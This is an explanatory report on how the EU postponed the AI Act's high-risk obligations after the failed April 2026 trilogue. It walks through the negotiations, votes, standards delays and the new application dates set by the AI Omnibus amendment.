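# The EU AI Act's August 2026 high-risk deadline after the failed April trilogue

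## What the AI Act required from 2 August 2026

On 28 April 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the EU's member states, failed to agree on a law to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to start on 2 August. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May, and the postponement became law on 27 July.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly produced.

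The Act's requirements depend on the risk a system poses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level down, only under certain conditions. The great majority of systems fall into the two lowest levels and face either no duties or only some transparency duties towards users. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

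### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes to high-risk status, one through product safety law and one through a list of sensitive uses.

The product route starts from Annex I, which lists EU safety laws that each cover one kind of product (the sectoral laws). Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counts 20 of them in *High-risk AI systems* and gives radio equipment, toys, machinery and medical devices as examples. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Second, the sectoral law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. If the law lets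 manufacturers certify the product themselves, the AI in it does not become high-risk by this route.

Lawyers usually call these embedded systems, though under Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) a system can serve a product's functions without being physically part of it. Annex I has two sections, and for products in Section B the Act works almost wholly through the sectoral law.

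Annex III contains the list of uses. A system intended for one of them is a stand-alone high-risk system, whatever product it does or does not belong to. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page groups the uses into eight areas:

- Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive attributes, recognising their emotions. Checking that someone is who they claim to be does not count.
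- Critical infrastructure: safety components in road traffic, digital networks, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Education: deciding admissions, marking work, judging what level of schooling a person should get, watching for cheating in tests.
- Employment: recruitment, promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks by a worker's behaviour or traits, monitoring performance.
- Essential services: eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, the pricing of life and health insurance, the ranking of emergency calls.
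- Law enforcement: polygraphs, the reliability of evidence, the risk that someone will offend or become a victim.
- Migration, asylum and border control: assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining visa and asylum applications.
- Justice and democratic processes: helping judges research and apply the law, influencing how people vote.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm because it does something minor, such as performing a narrow procedural task, polishing work that a person has already finished, or preparing material for a human assessment. It also exempts a system that looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human judgement behind them. A provider that relies on this exception must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and must still register the system.

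The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. A recruitment program that scores applicants is profiling them, so it is high-risk even if its maker believes it is harmless, whereas one that only converts CVs into a common layout might count as performing a narrow procedural task.

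### The original dates

Under the original Article 113, the high-risk rules applied to stand-alone systems (Annex III) from 2 August 2026 and to systems covered by the product route (Article 6(1)) from 2 August 2027. Several press reports wrongly gave the 2026 date for both. The article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 113* page, made the regulation as a whole apply from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Those exceptions include Article 6(1) and "the corresponding obligations", but not Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* accordingly put the full roll-out in August 2027.

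The mistake is easy to make because Article 113 doesn't mention stand-alone systems, so readers have to infer their date from the general rule. But it misidentifies who faced the deadline. The duties were due to apply in August 2026 to companies that sell or use software for hiring, lending, insurance and exams, and to public authorities. Makers of machinery and medical devices had another year.

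The Act's bans had already applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but fines for providers of those models also did not apply until 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High risk AI systems* that a high-risk system marketed before that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly.

### Providers and deployers

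Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each job applicant and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to hire shop staff.

The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One organisation can be both. If the chain commissioned a tool from a contractor and ran it under its own brand, it would take on the provider's duties as well. The law also covers providers outside the EU, such as one in California, if they sell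 the tool in the EU or if someone uses the tool's output there.

Most of the work falls on the provider, and most of it comes before the first sale.

The requirements begin with risk management, which is a continuous process under Article 9. The company has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) points out that the company also has to evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a screening tool, the obvious risk is discrimination, for example a score that drops whenever a CV shows a gap for childcare. A hurried shop manager could foreseeably misuse the tool by rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their applications.

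Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* summarises Article 10, on data governance, as requiring relevant, representative and high-quality data for training, validation and testing. If the tool was trained on ten years of hiring decisions at firms that mostly hired men, the company has to find that out and deal with it. Doing so can require data that EU law otherwise strictly protects, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The original Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, according to the recitals of the later amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

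The company must also draw up technical documentation containing at least what Annex IV prescribes, so that an authority can check the tool against the law. It must build the tool to record logs automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must write instructions for use and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. For a screening tool, that would presumably mean letting the recruiter see why an applicant scored badly and overrule the result. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. VDE, a German engineering and certification association, describes the corresponding check as confirming that the system's performance and security are maintained throughout its life.

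The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures and responsibilities, so that staff keep carrying out the other duties after the launch team has moved on. Once customers are using the tool, the company must monitor it and fix any problems.

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling its system, to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. A recruitment tool does not need an outside inspector. Systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, go through what the Act calls internal control, according to the text of Article 43 published by the law firm activeMind.legal. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to verify its own quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that its design and development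 process matches that documentation. Biometric systems are the only ones on the Annex III list that may need an outside body.

A company that assesses its own system has to decide questions such as how representative the data must be and how accurate the score must be. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are meant to answer these questions. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The late arrival of these standards was a main reason for the proposal to postpone.

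After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Article 16, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, lists these steps.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the supermarket chain's duties, which are lighter than the provider's and concern how the chain uses the tool. The chain must follow the instructions that came with the tool and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job. A temp who is afraid to contradict the software would not qualify. Where the chain controls what goes into the tool, it must make sure that the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Like the provider, it must keep the logs in its possession for at least six months.

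The chain must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when its staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and injuries, so screening out applicants by ethnic origin could well qualify.

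The chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer that uses such a system at the workplace must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, so the chain would have to do this if the tool also ranked shop staff who apply for promotion. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it is not.

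Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* puts the maximum fine for breaching the duties of providers and deployers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Above €500 million in turnover, the 3% figure is higher, so a supermarket chain that takes in €10 billion a year would risk up to €300 million. A software company with a turnover of €200 million would risk up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% for the banned practices.

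### How the EU amends a regulation

An EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state, without needing national legislation. Neither the Commission nor a national government can suspend it because its timing is inconvenient. Changing a date in the articles of the AI Act requires another law, which normally goes through the same procedure as the Act itself.

The Commission proposes a law. Parliament and the Council each settle a position on it, Parliament by a vote and the Council usually through Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in a trilogue. Any deal they reach is only political. Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the text, and lawyers and translators must finalise it in 24 languages. The presidents of the two institutions sign it, and the Official Journal publishes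 it. The law enters into force on the date it specifies, or by default on the twentieth day after publication. Its duties may not bind until a later date, called the application date.

The AI Act took almost eight months to go from informal agreement to entry into force. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, and their negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was signed on 13 June, published on 12 July and in force twenty days later. On 28 April 2026, the negotiators had no agreement and 96 days left before the 2 August deadline.

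The proposal under negotiation was the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus, which the Commission had put forward on 19 November 2025. It tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. According to the compliance vendor Annexa's *EU AI Act timeline 2026*, stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after confirmation that the standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Embedded systems would have had twelve months after confirmation, with a final deadline of 2 August 2028.

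## From the failed talks of 28 April to the amendment of 27 July

Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's idea of a start date that depended on the standards. Both wanted the same fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded systems, which the Commission had proposed only as final deadlines. So when the talks of 28 April failed, the two sides already agreed on the postponement and were arguing about other parts of the same law.

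### The mandates

Cyprus held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026, so Cypriot officials negotiated for all the member states, under a mandate from the ambassadors in Coreper. Coreper agreed on a first mandate on 13 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note that the Council's secretariat wrote for the ambassadors on 30 April, just after the talks had failed.

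Two parliamentary committees shared the file, and each had a rapporteur, the member who steers a law through Parliament and negotiates on its behalf. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), represented the internal market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, the civil liberties committee. The committees adopted a joint position in mid-March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

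The full Parliament followed on 26 March, voting 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions. Besides the new dates, Parliament's announcement of the vote lists a ban on "nudifier" systems, which produce fake nude images of real people, and lighter AI Act duties for products that sectoral laws already govern. Parliament also wanted more flexibility for companies on certain rules and support for firms that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

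Negotiators held the first trilogue on the same day, and MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) gave April as the target for a political deal. The three institutions only set out their priorities at the trilogue and left the detail to their staff, who met many times between 26 March and 17 April and settled most of the text.

On 22 April Coreper revised the Cypriot presidency's mandate, giving it some room to negotiate and setting red lines. On this item, the public minutes in the Council of the EU's *Summary record* (2026) record only that the committee prepared the next trilogue. According to the note of 30 April, the presidency had faced "near unanimous opposition" at that meeting to Parliament's main demand. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the sectoral laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which would take the products they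 cover almost wholly out of the AI Act.

### The night of 28 April

The session on 28 April was the second trilogue and the last one scheduled, and people had expected it to be fairly straightforward, according to *AI Act Omnibus* (IAPP, 2026), a commentary from an association of privacy professionals. *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026), a Reuters report, says the talks began at 1100 GMT (1 p.m. in Brussels) and lasted twelve hours. They broke down around 2 a.m. on 29 April, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, quoted in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026). Parliament's rapporteurs had planned to present the result at a press conference that morning, but it was cancelled at the last minute, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus*.

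The Council's note lists five matters that the negotiators still had to settle:

- the wording of the ban on nudifiers and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material;
- the place of the sectoral laws in Annex I, together with the definition of a safety component;
- the division of supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI models;
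- the extra time for makers of generative AI systems to mark their output as artificial;
- the date by which each member state must set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies can try out AI systems.

Reports agree that the talks failed over the sectoral laws. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) probably overstates the dispute over the nudifier ban by naming its details as another main point of contention. By 30 April the two sides had a preliminary agreement on the ban, and the draft annexed to the Council's note has only a handful of phrases left in square brackets, several about which body parts count as intimate.

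Nobody disputed the postponement, so it was not on the list of five. But Conventus Law (2026) explains that nothing in a trilogue is agreed until everything is agreed, so the new dates had to wait until the negotiators settled their dispute over Annex I.

The negotiators disagreed mainly about AI in products such as toys, lifts and machinery, whose makers already had an extra year to comply. But their failure to agree also kept the August 2026 deadline in place for companies that sold or used stand-alone systems, which had caused no comparable dispute.

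### Who stopped the talks

A Cypriot official gave Reuters the Council's version: "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament." According to the secretariat's note for the ambassadors, the presidency had offered a "very generous, enhanced compromise package," and Parliament had briefly seemed "on the verge of accepting" it. Parliament's side then told the Council that the package was not sufficient, and proposed to postpone the negotiations and hold another trilogue.

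In a statement that Bracy quotes, Kokalari said that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act. She said that the negotiators needed more time to finish before the high-risk rules began, and that the Council had to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy and overlapping regulations".

The Greens, who had two negotiators on Parliament's team, blamed the EPP and the Commission. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), a press release of 29 April, alleged that Parliament's EPP rapporteur had delayed for hours and that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had then proposed to stall the talks for two weeks instead of acting as an honest broker. According to the Greens, she and the EPP found a majority for the delay with the help of the far right, on orders from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz,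 and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Kim van Sparrentak, one of the two Green negotiators, called it "a German EPP coup". The other, Markéta Gregorová, said that both the Greens and the Council had shown openness.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. If a majority of Parliament's team took up Virkkunen's idea of a pause, the Council would still have heard the request from Parliament. Kokalari gave a reason for stopping but did not say who had asked to stop, so her statement contradicts neither version.

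The evidence about where the idea came from is weaker. Only the Greens name Virkkunen. The Council's note doesn't mention her, and the Council had no obvious reason to protect the Commission, though it may have left out how Parliament's team reached its decision. The claim about orders from Merz has even less support. Bracy reports that Merz had publicly backed looser rules for industrial AI, but that doesn't show that he instructed negotiators in Brussels.

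All three had a reason to tell the story as they did. The secretariat wanted the ambassadors to approve further concessions, which looked more worthwhile if Parliament had almost agreed. Kokalari was bargaining ahead of the next round. The Greens opposed the product exemption and wanted voters to blame the EPP for the delay. The note is probably the most reliable of the three accounts on the basic sequence of events, because it was a restricted working paper for officials who could ask the Cypriot negotiators what had happened.

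Foo's sources said that some countries, as well as some lawmakers, had insisted on exempting industries with their own safety rules, so the breakdown was not simply a dispute between Parliament and the governments. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DigitalEurope, welcomed the extra time and thanked both Germany and Parliament for pushing. Laura Caroli, who had worked on the original AI Act as an adviser in Parliament, thought the delay risked "torpedoing the AI Omnibus" but still saw a small window to fix it.

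### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators now had two deadlines. The high-risk rules would start to apply on 2 August, and the Cypriot presidency, which wanted to finish the negotiations itself, would hand over to Ireland at the end of June.

People close to the talks told Reuters to expect a gap of about two weeks before the next session, but it was eight days. In the note of 30 April, the ambassadors were asked how far they would go and given four options, the last of which was to move the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Before the new session, Virkkunen said she was "very confident" of an agreement, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI omnibus’* (2026).

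The third trilogue began on 6 May and took nine hours, ending with a deal in the early hours of 7 May. The Council agreed to move only one sectoral law, on machinery, to Section B. For the laws that stayed in Section A, the deal created a mechanism to limit the AI Act's duties where those laws already have similar requirements. Kokalari told reporters that Parliament had wanted to transfer twelve laws and that it had been "a major battle" (Agence Europe, *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*).

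The two sides settled the other open matters with less dispute. They agreed on the nudifier ban and gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes. They confirmed the AI Office as supervisor of systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but kept national authorities in charge in areas such as law enforcement, border control, the courts and finance. They also shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content.

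### The votes

Coreper approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reports that Parliament's two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions.

The full Parliament passed the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Compared with March, votes in favour had fallen by 146 and abstentions had risen by 151, while votes against had hardly grown.

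Most of the abstentions came from the right. The roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) breaks down as follows:

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
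| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The Patriots had first tried to have the deal thrown out. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that their motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. In the debate the day before, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Conservatives, said his group was abstaining because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Greens and The Left, by contrast, saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the nudifier ban.

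Even so, 35 of the 46 Greens who took part in the June vote backed the law. In April their group had accused the EPP of running the talks with the far right, but in June the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour. The three groups to the EPP's right supplied 33.

Votes also differed by nationality. Of the 90 German members who voted, 66 were in favour. Of the 73 French members, 7 were in favour and 57 abstained. Szczepanski (2026) notes in *AI Omnibus* that the French delegations in Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, while most members of their groups voted in favour.

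Parliament had adopted exactly the text that the negotiators had agreed, so the Council only had to approve it, as the secretariat explained on 22 June in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Coreper cleared the text on 24 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June, with one day of the Cypriot presidency left, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. Any formation of ministers can adopt a law that the ambassadors have already settled, and does so without debate, as an "A" item.

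No government seems to have opposed the AI Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026) name the countries that voted against or abstained on other laws that day, such as one on farmers' contracts, but name none for the Omnibus.

In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's note of 22 June, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about two deadlines that the deal had set for it. It had until August 2027 to write guidelines on how the high-risk rules and the sectoral laws fit together, and to specify where a sectoral law made parts of the AI Act unnecessary. The Commission pointed out that the guidelines would be due a year before the rules for embedded systems applied, and feared that the hurry would make them less reliable. The lawmakers had some reason to insist on a date, because late guidance had helped to cause the postponement.

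### How the law arrived in time

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law in Strasbourg on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August.

From the deal to entry into force, the AI Omnibus took 81 days. The AI Act had taken 236.

| Stage | AI Act | AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Deal to Parliament's vote | 95 days | 40 days |
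| Parliament's vote to Council's approval | 69 days | 13 days |
| Council's approval to signature | 23 days | 9 days |
| Signature to publication | 29 days | 16 days |
| Publication to entry into force | 20 days | 3 days |
| Total | 236 days | 81 days |

The comparison slightly favours the Omnibus, because the AI Act was a far longer text for lawyers and translators to finalise. Still, at the AI Act's pace, a deal struck on 7 May would not have become law until 29 December.

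The institutions moved through the usual procedure faster, without skipping any stage. EU legislation can go through as many as three readings, but the amendment needed only one because the institutions agreed before Parliament's first vote, and the AI Act had also passed at first reading. For a waste law on the same day, the Council made an exception to the eight weeks that the EU treaties reserve for national parliaments. It did not use that exception for the AI amendment, presumably because the Commission had published the proposal in November. In a press release on the adoption, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council said that it and Parliament had given the high-risk dates "utmost priority" because of the August deadline.

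The largest time savings compared with the AI Act came from the waits before the votes in Parliament and the Council, which were 111 days shorter in total. The shorter wait after publication saved only 17 days, but without it the law would have missed the deadline, because the default twenty days after publication on 24 July would have ended on 13 August.

The lawmakers therefore specified in Article 4 of the amending law that it would enter into force on the third day after publication, instead of the normal twentieth. Recital 46 justifies this by the need for legal certainty "with a view to the imminent general application" of the AI Act. The Official Journal could have published the law as late as 30 July, whereas the normal period would have required publication by 13 July, five days after the signature.

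That left six days to spare out of the 87 between the deal and the deadline. If the session of 6 May had also failed and the negotiators had needed another fortnight, the same 81-day process would have ended on 10 August, after the deadline. The institutions might have saved some time by shortening the 16 days between signature and publication, but they could not have saved much more without holding the votes earlier.

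### What still began on 2 August 2026

The amending law kept the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 but changed the list of exceptions in Article 113. The new list, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, gives explicit application dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

Stand-alone systems thus gained 16 months, the longest delay the Commission had proposed, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Embedded systems gained 12. The later dates apply to the high-risk classification, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Under the AI Act, the maker of a recruitment tool now has until December 2027 to complete a conformity assessment, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool need not tell applicants about it until then.

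The amendment also moved the cut-off for the exemption covering systems already on the market to the new application date. A stand-alone system that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Much of the rest of the Act was not delayed, and the European Parliament noted in its press release on the June vote that most provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026. For companies, the most visible of these were the transparency duties in Article 50. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work generally has to disclose it.

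Article 50(2) requires companies that make generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that other software can detect. The AI Omnibus gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that launched an image generator on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day.

The Council's press release described this as a cut in the grace period from six months to three, but the dates give four months, as does recital 38. Belgium regretted even a four-month grace period. It accepted that marking posed technical problems, but said in a statement for the Council's minutes that delaying protection against deepfakes carried considerable risk.

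The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, including the power to fine their providers, also began on 2 August 2026.

The AI Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems. The office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for some sectors. It can inspect a company's premises, seal its records and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For now, it can use these powers to enforce the bans and the transparency duties, but not the high-risk rules.

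The new bans on nudifiers and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material take effect on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for marking ends.

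## The case for postponing the high-risk rules

The Commission, the Council, most of Parliament and much of industry justified the later dates by arguing that the EU should not make companies comply with the high-risk rules before giving them the means to do so. When the talks failed on 28 April 2026, the European standards bodies had not approved any standard written for the AI Act, and the Commission had not published even a draft of its guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

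In recital 2 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council blame a compliance burden "heavier than expected" on late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and certification arrangements. In recital 40 they add late guidance to these delays. They conclude that keeping the August 2026 date would have put the start of the rules at risk and raised costs by more than keeping the date was worth.

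### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described this system in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates that reply to 12 February 2026.

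A standard for the AI Act goes through five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend as observers but do not take part in the drafting.
3. The national standards bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard.
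5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the last step has legal effect. Until then, a company that follows the standard gains no presumption that it complies with the Act.

For example, a company that sells a tool for scoring job applicants must look for bias in its training data, but the Act does not prescribe a test. Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and the same tool can pass one and fail another. With a cited standard, the company could run the prescribed tests, record the results and rely on the presumption of conformity. An authority that disagreed would have to show why. Without a cited standard, the company has to choose a measure itself, defend the choice in its documentation and hope that authorities in 27 countries accept it. If a standard then arrives with a different measure, the company may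 have to do the work again.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, reviewers check that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that others can reproduce the tests. Companies were missing such standards, and a company without one has to make those choices alone, which is hardest for small firms with no specialists of their own.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before Parliament and the Council agreed on what the Act would require, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission told the Ombudsman that they found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. No standard was finished by the April deadline.

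According to Parliament's research service, the Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with one based on the final Act and extended the deadline to August 2025. That gave the committee about two months, which was unrealistic because CEN and CENELEC already expected to finish only in 2026, as Euronews (2025) had reported in April. Slides published by the Council of the EU give a more plausible deadline of August 2026, but the research service is probably right, since Euronews also mentions August 2025 as the planned date.

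CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. Even with these shortcuts, they did not aim to have the standards ready until the fourth quarter of 2026. Supporters of postponement saw this as strong evidence, because the standards bodies themselves were planning to deliver after the August deadline.

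Commission representatives told the committee in November 2025 that the delay was largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, points to limited resources, an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no international standard had covered. In a separate post, he describes heated disputes over working methods and participation rules.

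The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, but decided the committee could not use it as a basis for the Act's quality management duty because the standard and the Act rest on different ideas of risk. The Commission also sent back the committee's draft on cybersecurity, which the drafters were rewriting at the end of 2025.

The first standard to be approved was EN 18286, on quality management. Public comment closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and published it in July. The Commission cited it in October 2026, which Parliament's research service gives, instead of July, as the publication date. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the Commission's decision as taking effect on 14 October.

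CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard mainly serves Article 17. It can help the recruitment company organise its procedures, documentation and responsibilities, but it doesn't specify how to test an applicant's score for bias. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, reports that the standards on bias, dataset quality, risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development in July 2026.

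### Guidelines, authorities and certifying bodies

A company has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can work out how to comply. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. In December 2025 the Commission was still holding workshops to gather material for them. It released a draft on 19 May, three and a half months after that deadline and twelve days after the deal on the AI Omnibus.

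The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets the key terms. The lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on the duties was still to come. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

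The table compares the main forms of support for companies when the talks failed and in the autumn of 2026.

| Support | Original deadline | On 28 April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard on quality management | April 2025 | Public comment over, not yet approved | Cited on 14 October |
| Standard on risk management | April 2025 | Not yet out for public comment | German public comment until 11 November |
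| Standards on datasets and bias | April 2025 | In development | In development |
| Guidelines on classification | 2 February 2026 | Unpublished | Draft published, final version planned for the end of the year |

National authorities were also set up late. The Act's chapter on governance had applied since 2 August 2025, which was meant to give governments a year to prepare before the high-risk rules began. The lawmakers cite the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" in recital 40, but the recitals contain no count of the member states that were late, so this part of their case is harder to weigh than the part about standards.

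They also give no count of notified bodies, the outside organizations that certify AI systems. Normally, only a body designated under the AI Act can assess these systems. According to recital 43, the EU still needed a list of codes to specify which kinds of AI each body was competent to assess. The lawmakers added that list in the amending law.

They also created a temporary way round the shortage. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, a body that already certifies products under certain sectoral laws may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products without a new designation. This permission ends in late January 2028, six months before the rules for embedded systems start. A medical device maker can use it to get a certificate early, but the certifying body will need a designation under the AI Act to continue assessing AI once the rules apply.

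### The movable start date

The Commission's November 2025 proposal addressed the problem by making the start of the rules depend on the availability of compliance support. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the proposed condition, a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would then have applied after six months for stand-alone systems and twelve for embedded systems, or on the final dates that later became law if those came first. The Commission's slides for member states, published by the Council of the EU, show the same timetable.

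For example, if the Commission had decided on 14 October 2026, when the first standard took legal effect, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started on 14 April 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date, because the final date would have arrived first.

The law firm Kennedys notes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the availability of standards alone would not have determined when the rules started. The Commission could in principle have decided that guidelines were enough, or that a published standard was not. The rules could therefore have started before every standard was finished, but companies would have had to guess what the Commission would accept.

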